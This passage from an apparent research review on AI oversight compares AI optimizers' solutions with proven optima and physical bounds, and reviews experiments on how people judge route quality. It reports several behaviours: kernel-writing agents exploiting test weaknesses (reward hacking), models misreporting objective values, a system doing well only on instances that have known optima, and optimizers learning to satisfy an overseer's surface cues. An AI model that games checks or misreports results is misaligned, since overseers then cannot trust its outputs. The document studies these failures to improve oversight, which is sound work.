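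On large circuits, the gap between the tools' results and the optimum varied widely by machine. ML-QLS found the optimum every time on the 16-qubit machine. On larger machines, IBM's LightSABRE used on average 1.95 times the necessary number of SWAPs on Sycamore, 12 times on IBM's 53-qubit Rochester and 234 times on IBM's 127-qubit Eagle. It was the best of the four tools on Sycamore and Eagle, while ML-QLS did better on Rochester. Two other tools used more than 800 times the necessary number on Eagle. Sycamore and Rochester are almost the same size, but Rochester has fewer connections between its qubits. An overseer who had learned the usual gap on one of them could therefore be badly wrong about the other.

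The figure of 234 also depends on counting only the SWAPs. The Eagle circuits each had 3,000 two-qubit gates before layout, and each SWAP adds three more. If a circuit needs 10 SWAPs and the tool inserts 2,340, the finished circuit has 10,020 two-qubit gates when 3,030 would have been enough. That is 3.3 times the optimum, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 234 times.

In one case on the 16-qubit machine, Ping and colleagues traced an error to a single decision. LightSABRE had begun with the optimal arrangement and was choosing between two SWAPs. It scored each SWAP by how close together the qubits in the next 20 gates would be, weighting all 20 equally. LightSABRE picks the SWAP with the lower score, so it chose the worse one, at 0.65, over the better one, at 0.70. It then needed four SWAPs for a stretch of the circuit where two would have been enough.

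A more recent test shows how much the verdict on a tool can depend on the kind of instance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit compilation in the quspect quantum SDK*, ran IBM's Qiskit software, whose default router is LightSABRE, on both sets of circuits. Qiskit found a layout without SWAPs for 247 of 248 QUEKO circuits, which would suggest that it was practically perfect. On 60 QUBIKOS circuits, it used 4.1 times the necessary number of SWAPs. (Xu and colleagues report results for machines with up to 54 qubits, so this figure isn't comparable with the one for Eagle.)

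Their own software, quspect, used 2.5 times as many SWAPs as necessary. It does not try to minimize SWAPs, because later steps can merge some of them with neighboring gates with little overhead. On the smaller machines it inserted 10 to 21% more SWAPs than Qiskit, but across the whole set its finished circuits had fewer two-qubit gates in 59 of 60 cases. An overseer who correctly judged the finished circuits would look mistaken if researchers scored the judgment by SWAP count.

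### Planted solutions

Physicists use a similar method to test quantum annealers, machines that search for the lowest-energy state of many interacting parts. The Santa Fe Institute describes it as a kind of reverse engineering called planting solutions, and notes that testing gets harder as the machines grow more powerful.

One way to plant a solution uses rings of switches, where each switch can be up or down. Suppose four switches form a ring. Three of the links between neighbors carry a penalty if the two switches differ, and the fourth carries the same penalty if they match. Avoiding every penalty would require exactly one change of position around the ring, which is impossible because the number of changes must be even. Setting all the switches to "up" incurs only one penalty and is therefore optimal. A physicist can combine thousands of overlapping rings, and "all up" remains optimal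 for the whole because it is optimal for each ring. To hide the answer, the physicist then swaps the labels "up" and "down" on a random selection of switches and adjusts the penalties to match.

### What comparisons between tools missed

Before QUEKO, according to Tan and Cong, researchers in their field could only compare their tools with one another. The same had been true of chip placement. Researchers could tell which tool was best, but not how far its results were from the optimum. An overseer who knows only that an AI system's solution beats the known alternatives also can't tell how close it is to optimal.

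Xu and colleagues provide an example that doesn't rely on specially built instances. They compared three routing programs on 24 standard circuits for a 20-qubit IBM machine. LightSABRE inserted 20,063 SWAPs in total. SimpleTES, a program that a language model had helped to evolve, inserted 13,980, or 30% fewer. Their own search program inserted only 5,019, so at least 64% of SimpleTES's SWAPs were unnecessary, and the optimum may be lower than 5,019. SimpleTES's lead over LightSABRE was also less secure than these totals suggest, since on 117 other instances it inserted only 1% fewer SWAPs in total and did worse on 65 of them.

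Knowing the optimum also seems to have changed what engineers worked on. Tan and Cong credit the PEKO results with prompting research that shortened wires by the equivalent of two or more generations of progress in chip manufacturing. Cong helped create PEKO, so he isn't a neutral judge of its influence.

The researchers in these studies did not ask anyone to estimate a gap before revealing it. The evidence that experts were too optimistic is mainly remarks made afterward, such as Tan and Cong's statement that the gaps surprised them. Cong also co-authored the PEKO, QUEKO and QUBIKOS studies, so much of this evidence comes from one research group, although Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found large gaps independently. The measurements cover the tools' performance, not experts' expectations. An engineer who looked at one of mPL's layouts in 2003 might have guessed that it used 5%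 too much wire or 50%, and we can't tell which from the measured average of 46%.

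## AI optimizers measured against optima and physical limits

Engineers designed most of the tools in those tests. AI models now produce solutions, policies and entire optimization programs, and several studies from 2026 measured the results against a proven optimum or a bound. The gaps ranged from zero to almost 100%, and one model's gaps spanned that range on a single instance.

### Answers without a solver

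In February 2026, Tso and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten kinds of business problem, and had one attempt at each to return a complete solution. GPT-5.2-pro did best, but only 65.0% of its answers were feasible, and 30.5% were both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum.

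The quality of the feasible answers depended heavily on the kind of problem. These figures combine all six models:

| Problem | Feasible answers | Median gap of feasible answers | Share of feasible answers within 0.1% of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | 71% | 0.00% | 60% |
| Choosing what to produce | 83% | 0.03% | 68% |
| Order fulfillment | 79% | 1.16% | 14% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 77% | 1.32% | 45% |
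| Facility location | 85% | 9.41% | 0% |
| Vehicle routing | 42% | 9.85% | 0% |

Facility location had the highest share of feasible answers, but even the best of its 102 feasible answers was 0.80% above the optimum. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models followed sensible rules, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones. These rules satisfy the constraints but neglect trade-offs between fixed costs, running costs and capacity. An overseer who had learned from shift scheduling that feasible answers are usually optimal would underestimate the typical gap in facility location by about 9 percentage points.

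The models' averages are harder to compare because they include only feasible answers and so cover different tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, at 96.0% of the optimal value, against 93.8% for GPT-5.2. But only 49% of Claude's answers were feasible, compared with 64% of GPT-5.2's, and the tasks Claude solved may have been easier. On some tasks, any feasible answer may also be close to optimal.

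Each model also had to report its solution's objective value, and got it wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. The median error on those tasks was between 4% and 21%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2-pro once returned a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. An overseer who relied on the reported value could therefore badly misjudge how far a solution was from the optimum, even with a good estimate of the optimum. Recalculating the objective value of a single solution is easy and removes this source of error.

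### Policies that match the exact optimum

Models do much better when they can write and run code. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (August 2026), Baek gave four models a mathematical description of each problem and a Python environment without commercial optimization software. For most problems, the model could use up to an hour of computing time. Baek wrote one prompt per task, with no hints about good methods. In one version, the model saw a specific instance and returned a solution for it. In the other, it saw only a general description of the problem class and wrote an algorithm that had to handle every instance in the class.

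One test involved a shop that waits two to four periods for each delivery and loses any customer who finds the shelf empty. Six of these instances were small enough to solve exactly by dynamic programming. The table shows each model's largest gap on them:

| Model | Released | One policy per instance | One algorithm for the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 8.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.07% | 3.3% |
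| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.07% | 0.14% |

Gaps this small are within or close to the error of the simulation that measured the costs. Sampling error made some policies appear to cost up to 0.05% less than the optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched the optimum almost exactly on six instances with two suppliers and on seven small queueing networks, where the controller decides which queue each server works on. Its largest gap on the queueing networks was 0.006%.

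The table also shows how quickly an overseer's experience can go out of date. Someone who learned in late 2025 that class-wide algorithms for this problem produced solutions 30% or more above the optimum would have been far too pessimistic about the models released the following summer.

GPT-5.6 Sol did so well on the queueing networks because it chose to solve them by dynamic programming. An AI system that works this way could provide its table of values as a certificate. But these results are weak evidence about larger problems, where dynamic programming takes too long and the model has to use a heuristic. The AI system then uses a different and better method on exactly the instances whose optimum is known. This is a serious problem for the whole proposal. Researchers can reduce it by choosing instances whose optimum they know because they built the instance around it or ran a long computation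 that the AI system can't repeat.

### The same model without a certificate

Baek also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on six queueing networks called reentrant lines, in which jobs return to the same station at several stages of production. They have up to 21 queues, too many for dynamic programming. The best method reported earlier was a policy that other researchers had trained separately for each network by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error. GPT-5.6 Sol's policies cost about 5% less on average:

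| Stations in the network | Policy for this network | Algorithm for all reentrant lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9% | +1.1% |
| 3 | −8.6% | −6.5% |
| 4 | −8.7% | −8.5% |
| 5 | +0.5% | −6.3% |
| 6 | −16.6% | −9.8% |
| 7 | +2.2% | −0.1% |

The percentages compare each policy's cost with the trained policy's cost. On the small networks, a gap of zero meant that no policy could do better. Here, a policy that cuts cost by 5% could be optimal, or a further 30% reduction could still be possible.

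Some results in the table show that a policy was far from optimal. For the six-station network, GPT-5.6 Sol's general algorithm cost 9.8% less than the best method reported earlier, but its other policy cost 16.6% less than that method, so the general algorithm was at least 8% above the optimum. For the five-station network, the policy designed for that network cost 7% more than the general one. When Claude Fable 5 designed a policy for each network, it saved an average of 9.0%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. These comparisons give minimum gaps from the optimum, but a maximum would require a lower bound on the optimal cost.

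Baek then looked at how the general algorithm worked. It gives each queue *q* a score and sends each station to its highest-scoring queue that has jobs waiting:

score = μ(*wX* − γ*w*′*X*′) + *B*

Here μ is the service rate, *X* is the number of jobs in the queue, and *X*′ is the number in the queue they will join next. The algorithm uses simulation to choose the weights *w* and *w*′, the discount γ and the bonus *B*. The score is high when a queue is long and the next one is short, so a station avoids adding to a long queue further along the line.

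This rule is the one Dai and Lin published in 2005, with two small changes. When Baek tuned the older rule as well, its average cost was within about 0.25% of the new version's. The saving over the reinforcement-learning policy therefore didn't require a new idea, and the earlier comparison had left out a strong competitor. The tuned rules' similar costs don't show that they are nearly optimal, because they all have the same basic form and a different kind of policy might be cheaper.

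The clearest example of what a certificate adds comes from a third prompt, in which Baek asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a single algorithm to control any queueing network up to a certain size. On the reentrant lines, the algorithm's cost was between 2.7% lower and 9.5% higher than that of the trained policies, which looks tolerable for such a general algorithm. But on the seven small networks with a known optimum, its cost was between 2.8% and 98.2% above the optimum. The worst result was on a network of only two servers and two queues, which GPT-5.6 Sol had controlled optimally when Baek asked about it specifically.

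In another of Baek's tests, which did have a bound, a shop has to choose which products to display to customers who may switch from one product to another. On all 971 instances, an existing method earned within 0.5% of a proven upper bound on revenue, and GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm earned within 0.1% of the best existing method. The algorithm's revenue was therefore at most about 0.6% below the optimum.

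A related set of 628 instances was designed to be hard for standard heuristics, but it was easier than its reputation suggested. Baek noticed that every instance contained only two types of product, as far as customers' preferences were concerned. A program can therefore solve each instance exactly by sorting the products of each type by price and trying every possible number of products from each type. An overseer who trusted the label "hard" would have expected worse solutions than the models produced.

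Baek could not rule out that the models had seen some of these instances or their solutions in training, and ran most queries only once. Neither problem affects the measured gaps, but both limit what the gaps imply about other instances.

### Programs scored against a solver's solution

*FrontierOR* asks models to write programs for much larger problems, typically with about 40,000 variables. The benchmark first appeared in May 2026, and its authors later added models released up to August. The models read a description in ordinary language and write a program, which gets the same hour of computing time as Gurobi. Three of the twelve models scored as follows:

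| Model | Feasible | Within 1% of Gurobi's solution, or better | Also at least as fast as Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in this study than in Baek's. The most likely reasons are that the instances were far larger, the problems weren't described mathematically, and the model couldn't test its program before submitting it, except to fix crashes. Its typical gap in one study would not reliably predict its gap in the other.

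Many of Gurobi's solutions are not proven optimal, so the scores depend on how good the reference is. FrontierOR reimplemented the specialized algorithms from the research papers behind the tasks and used them as the reference in place of Gurobi. Claude Fable 5's programs were unchanged, but the share of instances on which they met both the quality and speed requirements fell from 39% to 22%, and from 51% to 20% on the 50 hardest tasks. Most of the drop came from speed, since the share on which they met the quality requirement barely changed.

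The original scores on the 50 hardest tasks show the same dependence. Claude Fable 5 met both requirements more often on these tasks than on the full set (51% versus 39%), even though it produced fewer feasible solutions. Gurobi used nearly all of its hour on most of the hard instances, so its speed was easier to match. An overseer who saw only these percentages might conclude that the model was better at hard problems.

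Revising the programs with feedback raised the scores. Three systems used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise the best single-attempt programs for the hardest tasks, with 20 trials per task on one instance. On four other instances of each task, the best system raised the share that met both requirements from 51% to 78%. The share was 98% on the instance used for the trials, so results on the instance used to select a program again overstated its quality.

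### When a shortcut invalidates the proof

A solver can prove that a solution is optimal only for the problem it receives. When a language model writes the program, that problem can easily differ from the intended one, as Wang, Song and colleagues showed in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026). They had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for 100 problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances. They counted a solution to an optimization problem as correct only if it was optimal.

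The models did best when they described the problem in Python and left the search to CP-SAT, an established solver from Google. With this approach, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved 44% of the instances correctly, GPT-5.3-Codex's solved 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's solved 72%. When the models had to write the search themselves, their programs solved 29%, 63% and 61% respectively, and more of the answers they returned were wrong.

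Wang and colleagues then asked the models to make their programs efficient as well as correct. The median speedup was only 3 to 12%. Correctness hardly changed for the two stronger models, but it fell from 44% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2's programs using CP-SAT. One reason was that models sometimes added an unproven bound on the answer to speed up the solver.

For example, the optimum for the five-sided ring is three corners, but suppose a model mistakenly adds a constraint requiring at least four. The solver will then report four corners as optimal. Its proof is correct for the altered problem, so even a formally verified checker would accept the log, although four is 33% above the true optimum. The overseer can catch the mistake only by comparing the solver's constraints with the original problem.

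Some added bounds are harmless. Those GPT-5.3-Codex added were usually true, and its programs containing them were correct slightly more often than the versions it wrote when not asked for speed. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs with added bounds lost 6.7 percentage points in correctness on average. Models also misdescribed problems when not asked for speed, for example by dropping a constraint from a long description. In a calibration test, researchers should therefore compute the certificate from their own version of the problem, never from the AI system's.

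### Strong play and exact play

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used exact solvers to grade game-playing programs move by move. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Systems of this kind have beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Kong and colleagues used the method to train their own programs for two smaller games.

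In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it and every square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. As in the game of removing one or two stones, a perfect player leaves the opponent in a lost position whenever possible.

Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of each program that learned from the exact solver's moves as well as from its own games. They graded 60 complete games per version and a small sample of positions reached by random moves:

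| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 79% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
| Connect Four | Self-play and solver | 85% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 61% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play and solver | 95% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 47% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
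| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play and solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

On both Chomp boards, the programs trained only by self-play made a mistake on the first move of every game. In Connect Four, they usually made one within the first few moves. The Connect Four solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may have delayed a win without forfeiting it.

The last Chomp program made no mistakes in 793 graded moves in games played from the start, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions, probably because its own play had never led to positions like them. An overseer who sees only typical situations can miss such flaws.

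Results can also hide mistakes when the opponent fails to exploit them. In 814 positions from the Connect Four self-play games, the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but went on to win from 117 of them (14%). An overseer who judged those 117 positions by the final result would have thought the player was doing well.

This small study covered two simple games, with three training runs per version. It shows that programs trained by self-play can fall far short of perfect play, but not that DeepMind's much larger systems make mistakes as often.

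### A physical limit on running time

Another kind of limit is how fast a computer chip can run a program. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, spend much of their time on small programs called kernels, which do tasks such as multiplying matrices. Developers now use AI agents to write faster kernels, and usually report the speedup over a standard version in PyTorch, a popular software library. In *SOL-ExecBench*, published in March, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Nvidia instead calculated a minimum running time for each of 235 tasks from the properties of the chip. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest the hardware could go.

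A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the chip has a top speed for each. The bound is whichever takes longer:

*T*_SOL = max(operations / peak computing speed, bytes moved / peak memory speed)

One task in the benchmark needs about 54 billion operations and has to move 126 megabytes of data. Moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's top memory speed of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum time for the task.

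Like most bounds in earlier sections, this one comes from a relaxation. It assumes that the chip always runs at top speed and can compute and move data at the same time without waiting. Real kernels rarely do this, so the bound may be well below the shortest achievable time.

Lin and colleagues score a kernel by comparing its running time *T* with the bound and with a baseline time *T*_base:

score = 1 / (1 + (*T* − *T*_SOL) / (*T*_base − *T*_SOL))

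A kernel that reaches the bound scores 1, and one that matches the baseline scores 0.5. If the bound is 50 microseconds, the baseline 100 and the kernel 75, the score is 1 / (1 + 25/50), or 0.67. With a slower baseline of 200 microseconds, the same kernel would score 0.86, although it would be no closer to the bound. The certified gap is 50% with either baseline, so it is a better measure than the score for testing an overseer's estimate.

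Lin and colleagues ran a team of AI agents on all the tasks and found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the bound (*r* = 0.10, both on logarithmic scales). Some kernels ran ten times as fast as the PyTorch version but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

Speedup over PyTorch doesn't show how close a kernel is to its bound, because the PyTorch versions varied greatly in quality. Suppose two tasks each have a bound of 10 microseconds. If the PyTorch version of the first takes 1,000 microseconds and the new kernel takes 100, the speedup is tenfold, but the kernel still takes ten times as long as the bound. If the second goes from 12 microseconds to 11, the speedup is only 9%, but the kernel is within 10% of the bound. An overseer who used speedup to judge how close the kernels were to optimal would be wrong about both.

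Lin and colleagues also validated their score by showing that it had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the possible time saving that a kernel achieved. This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because when the PyTorch version is the baseline, as it was in this test, the score always equals 1 / (2 − *h*), where *h* is that share, so the two must rise together. By this formula, the agents' median score of 0.732 means that the typical kernel achieved about 63% of the possible saving between the PyTorch time and the bound.

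### When a kernel beats the bound

Some of the agents' submissions exploited weaknesses in the test instead of doing the work faster. Automatic checks and a language-model judge together flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for this, and Lin and colleagues rejected them. A bound adds a check that comparison with other software can't provide, because a running time below the physical minimum proves that something is wrong.

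The error may also be in the bound, so the benchmark's rules call for a review of both the submission and the bound. The software calculates the bound using the size and shape of the data but not its values, and a kernel may be able to skip some work legitimately if, for example, many values repeat. The software also counts the operations in the calculation as written, so a mathematically equivalent method with fewer steps, such as fast matrix multiplication, could in principle beat the bound. A language model helps translate unfamiliar operations into a standard form before the software counts them. The software tests each translation by comparing outputs, but a mistake it misses could make the bound too high.

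Physical limits provide weaker certificates than the proof for the tour of Korean bars, because that proof covers every possible tour, while the running-time bound depends on assumptions about which computation is necessary. An inventive optimizer may find a way to avoid some of that computation. If an overseer disagrees with such a bound, researchers shouldn't automatically assume that the overseer is wrong.

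Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Huawei derived a more detailed bound for the company's Ascend chips in *CANN Bench*, published in July. They divide the chip into six units that can work at the same time, some for arithmetic and some for moving data. For any way of organizing the work, the total time is at least that of the busiest unit. The bound is the lowest such time over the possible ways to organize the work:

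*T*_HW = min over implementations of (max over units of the unit's working time)

Moving data was the bottleneck in 63% of the 1,060 test cases. The bound accounts for how much data fits in the chip's internal memory, so it can be tighter than one based only on total arithmetic and total data.

This limit is a true minimum only if the search covers every useful way to organize the work. If the search leaves out the best one, the calculated minimum will be too high and a real kernel could beat it, although Gao, Pan and colleagues write that no real program can. Foresight bounds for policies have the same weakness.

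### Baselines that change

A fixed bound is a more stable reference than existing software, which can improve or run with different settings. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (July 2026) reexamined a popular benchmark that compares AI-written kernels with PyTorch. They tested seven models, took the fastest correct result of five attempts at each task, and averaged the speedups. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch.

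Zhang and colleagues then turned on a PyTorch setting that uses the chip's fast matrix hardware. Many practitioners already use this setting. They also tested the kernels' correctness on a wider range of inputs. GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven models, but its average fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, almost all of the drop came from the PyTorch setting, which lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The stricter tests lowered it further to 0.85.

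The kernels had not changed, but their measured result went from a clear improvement to a small loss. An overseer relying on the first comparison would have approved many kernels that made programs slower. Even the corrected figure is not enough to tell whether GPT-5.5's kernels or PyTorch's were close to the best possible, because the benchmark includes no bound on how fast a kernel could run.

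## How well people judge solutions whose optimum is known

To test oversight, researchers also need to know how people would judge solutions like those in the last section. Psychologists have partly answered this for the traveling salesman problem, which they have used since the 1990s to study how people solve visual puzzles. In most of these experiments people draw tours, but in a few they judge finished ones. None of the experiments below produced percentage estimates of the gap from the optimum, so researchers can't calculate signed errors or a calibration curve from them, but they show roughly which gaps people notice and which features of a tour mislead them.

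### Drawing a good tour

People are good at drawing short tours through dots on a flat map. In *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, Ormerod and Chronicle (1999) describe an earlier experiment with maps of 10 and 20 cities. On every map, the best tour anyone drew was within 0.3% of the estimated optimum, though ordinary attempts vary more. Even the best tours from a simple program that always goes to the nearest unvisited city were 7.3% too long on average. In *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures*, Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006) report that people in several of their own studies drew tours up to about 25% longer than the best known.

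This skill seems to depend on having a map whose layout reflects the distances. In *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people maps of ten cities whose positions were unrelated to the travel times, so participants had to rely on the times printed on the links. They had 90 seconds per map and could earn up to a dollar for each, depending on how close they came to the optimum. On average, the optimum was 83% of the length of the submitted tour, so a typical tour was about 20% too long. Only 4% of the tours were optimal. Participants still did much better than chance, since random tours averaged 55% on the same measure. Reading numbers and building a tour by clicking may also have made the task harder, so the scrambled map may not explain the whole difference from the earlier experiment.

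Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, used maps of 50 cities in two colors. Switching colors carried a penalty of twice the distance between the two cities, which the distances alone didn't show. Participants' tours were between 3% and 32% longer than optimal, a wider spread than on ordinary maps. Some people switched colors only twice, while one switched 22 times on average.

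Most business problems have costs and rules that a map can't show, such as delivery times and vehicle capacities. If people judge tours with the same visual skill they use to draw them, they will probably judge tours on plain maps better than real delivery plans.

### Rating how a tour looks

Ormerod and Chronicle first tested whether short tours look better. They made five tours for each of six ten-city maps. One tour per map was optimal, and the other four were about 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% longer than the optimum. They asked 24 students to rate each of the 30 tours as a figure, from 1 (good) to 5 (poor), without asking about its length. The ratings got steadily worse as the tours got longer. Tour length accounted for about 49% of the variance in the ratings, and the choice of map for about 5%.

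The longer tours may have looked worse for a reason other than their length. Vickers and colleagues pointed out that these tours may have contained more crossings, where one leg cuts across another, and that the maps were unusually regular, because Ormerod and Chronicle had made most of them by moving a few points inward from a circle. Vickers and colleagues therefore made 162 tours of 25 random cities, none with a crossing. A third were within 5% of the length of a reference solution, a third were 10–15% longer than it, and a third 20–25% longer. Participants rated each tour's attractiveness from 0 to 5.

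In an early version of the paper, Vickers and colleagues found that average ratings closely followed tour length. A formula based on the gap and the number of cities on the map's outer boundary had a correlation of 0.94 with those ratings, and the gap accounted for nearly all of the formula's predictive power. The published version adds that participants differed consistently, with some preferring a short outline around a given area and others a long one. An average over many raters can therefore follow tour length even if some of them prefer long tours.

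Ratings of attractiveness don't translate into percentages either, nor do the ratings of intelligence that *How Optimal is Too Optimal?* collected for other people's tours. A person may know that a tour is too long and still find it attractive.

### Recognizing the shortest tour

In three further experiments, Ormerod and Chronicle asked participants directly whether a tour was the shortest possible. Fourteen people answered without a time limit, and two groups of 22 had two seconds per tour. The maps and the range of gaps were the same as before.

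All three groups usually recognized the optimal tours and rejected the ones that were about 45% too long, but they made many more mistakes on tours in between. In the last experiment, participants were nearly perfect at both extremes but no better than chance on tours about 15% too long, accepting roughly half of them as the shortest possible. The size of the gap between a tour's length and the optimum accounted for about 51% of the variance in errors.

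An overseer who accepted such a tour would be too optimistic by about 15 percentage points. Errors in this range matter because the language models that Tso and colleagues tested had median gaps of about 10% in facility location and vehicle routing. Two seconds is very little time, but participants without a time limit also struggled with the intermediate tours. They chose to spend only about two to six seconds on each tour, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could judge tours with careful study.

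The experiments also can't show whether people can tell an optimal tour from a nearly optimal one. In the untimed experiment, half of the tours in the "optimal" group were about 2.6% longer than the optimum, and Ormerod and Chronicle counted "yes" as the right answer for these too.

In the last experiment, participants usually saw the cities alone before the tour appeared. A preview of a tenth of a second made their answers faster but no more accurate. Ormerod and Chronicle think people quickly form an impression of the best overall shape and then compare the tour with it. People may accept a tour that is 15% too long because it has roughly the right shape.

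### Crossings and enclosed area

On a flat map, a tour with a crossing is never optimal. Suppose the leg from A to C crosses the leg from B to D at a point X. We can replace them with legs from A to B and from C to D, and travel the stretch between C and B in reverse. The direct line from A to B is shorter than going through X, and so is the line from C to D. Adding the two gives

AB + CD < (AX + XB) + (CX + XD) = AC + BD

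so the new tour is shorter. A crossing is therefore a simple certificate that a tour can be improved. But it doesn't show by how much, or whether the tour is longer than a different one without crossings.

In *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, MacGregor (2017) tested whether people treat crossings as a sign that a tour is longer. He showed 20 volunteers 30 pairs of tours and gave them ten seconds per pair to pick the shorter one. Both tours in a pair went through the same 10 or 20 cities, but he rotated one to hide this. Their lengths were within 2% of each other. In 20 of the pairs, one tour had a crossing and was almost always slightly shorter. In the other ten, neither tour had a crossing, but one enclosed a smaller area.

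A second group of 20 then compared tours with different numbers of crossings and more pairs with different areas. The table shows how often people judged the first kind of tour to be the shorter. The effect size is the distance from chance, measured in standard deviations between participants:

| Comparison | First kind judged shorter | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing or a crossing (first group) | 66% | 0.63 |
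| No crossing or one crossing | 67% | 0.82 |
| No crossing or several crossings | 71% | 0.98 |
| One crossing or several crossings | 46% | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger area (first group) | 62% | 0.73 |
| Smaller or larger area | 66% | 0.83 |

Most answers about tours with crossings were wrong, because the tour with the crossing was usually the shorter one. Further crossings made no clear difference, so people seem to have noticed only whether a tour had any. In the first group, 15 of the 20 participants said they had used crossings, and 13 of those took them as a sign of a longer tour. Only six mentioned area or a related feature, but the second group picked the smaller of two areas 91% of the time, so the differences in area were easy to see.

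These pairs were a hard test because the tours differed in length by less than 2%, which hardly anyone could see. People who can't see the difference they were asked about may use whatever difference they can see. The results don't show how strongly crossings would sway someone comparing tours that differ in length by 20%.

MacGregor came close to collecting a numerical estimate. People in the second group recorded each choice by enlarging the tour they judged shorter until both looked equally long. The amount of enlargement would have shown how large each person thought the difference was, but the paper reports only which tour they chose.

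### Choosing the best of four tours

Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, set a task closer to what an overseer might do. They asked 120 people recruited online to pick the shortest of four tours in each of 50 sets. Four simple heuristics had produced the tours, and those in each set went through the same 30 to 70 random cities. Participants were right 47% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 51%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

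Kyritsis and colleagues call it a paradox that people draw such good tours but struggle to compare finished ones. This may be because people can draw a good tour without knowing its length, but to compare two finished tours they have to judge the lengths of dozens of legs by eye. The participants were also unpaid and had instructions to be quick without sacrificing quality. A manager choosing a route that drivers will follow every day would presumably spend longer comparing the options.

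We also can't tell from the 47% how much worse the wrongly chosen tours were. If the best two tours differ by half a percent, confusing them hardly matters. The relevant measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice. Kyritsis and colleagues don't report it, but they have published their data, so others could calculate it. However, the data contain no proven optima, so the gap between the chosen tours and the optimum would still be unknown.

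The pictures contained much more information than the participants used. Kyritsis and colleagues trained a statistical model on each tour's enclosed area, number of crossings and variation in leg length, all relative to the other tours in its set of four. When the model classified a tour as the shortest of its set, it was right 96% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with the participants' 47%, because the model had learned from labeled examples and had an easier task. It classified tours one at a time, and by the counts in the paper, 46% of the tours in its test were the shortest of their set. The result still shows that visible features were good signs of length for these heuristics. The participants' choices followed such features only loosely, with area, crossings and length together explaining about 14% of the variation in what they chose.

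Kyritsis and colleagues describe their results as consistent with MacGregor's, but their findings on area differ. MacGregor's participants tended to judge the tour with the smaller area to be shorter, while Kyritsis and colleagues' participants, who chose among four tours, tended to pick those with larger areas. This may be partly because Kyritsis and colleagues left out some of the area inside tours that cross themselves, and partly because tours with larger areas were in fact shorter in their set. It is therefore unclear whether people rely on area itself or on something that usually accompanies it.

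Kyritsis and colleagues are also mistaken to compare their 47% accuracy with success rates of 66% and 91% in MacGregor's experiments. The 66% is how often people judged the tour with a crossing to be longer, which was usually wrong, and the 91% is how often they identified the smaller area. Neither is a success rate for judging length, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the later participants did worse. Kyritsis and colleagues also weren't justified in using these figures to raise their estimate of the success rate to 54%.

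### When a sign of quality stops working

These two experiments suggest that a cue can work well for an overseer on one set of solutions and fail on another, and that the overseer may have no way of telling which set they are looking at. Crossings and similar features were a good guide to length among the tours from ordinary heuristics. But people who trusted crossings mostly chose the longer tour in MacGregor's pairs, because he had selected pairs in which the usual relationship was reversed.

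An AI system that learned from an overseer's approval could produce tours that have no crossings but are still poor, without anyone intending it. Removing crossings from a tour is easy, and an overseer who dislikes crossings would reward it. None of the 162 tours that Vickers and colleagues made had a crossing, yet a third of them were at least 20% longer than the reference solution. If approval depended on crossings alone, the system would not be rewarded for shortening its tours once the crossings were gone.

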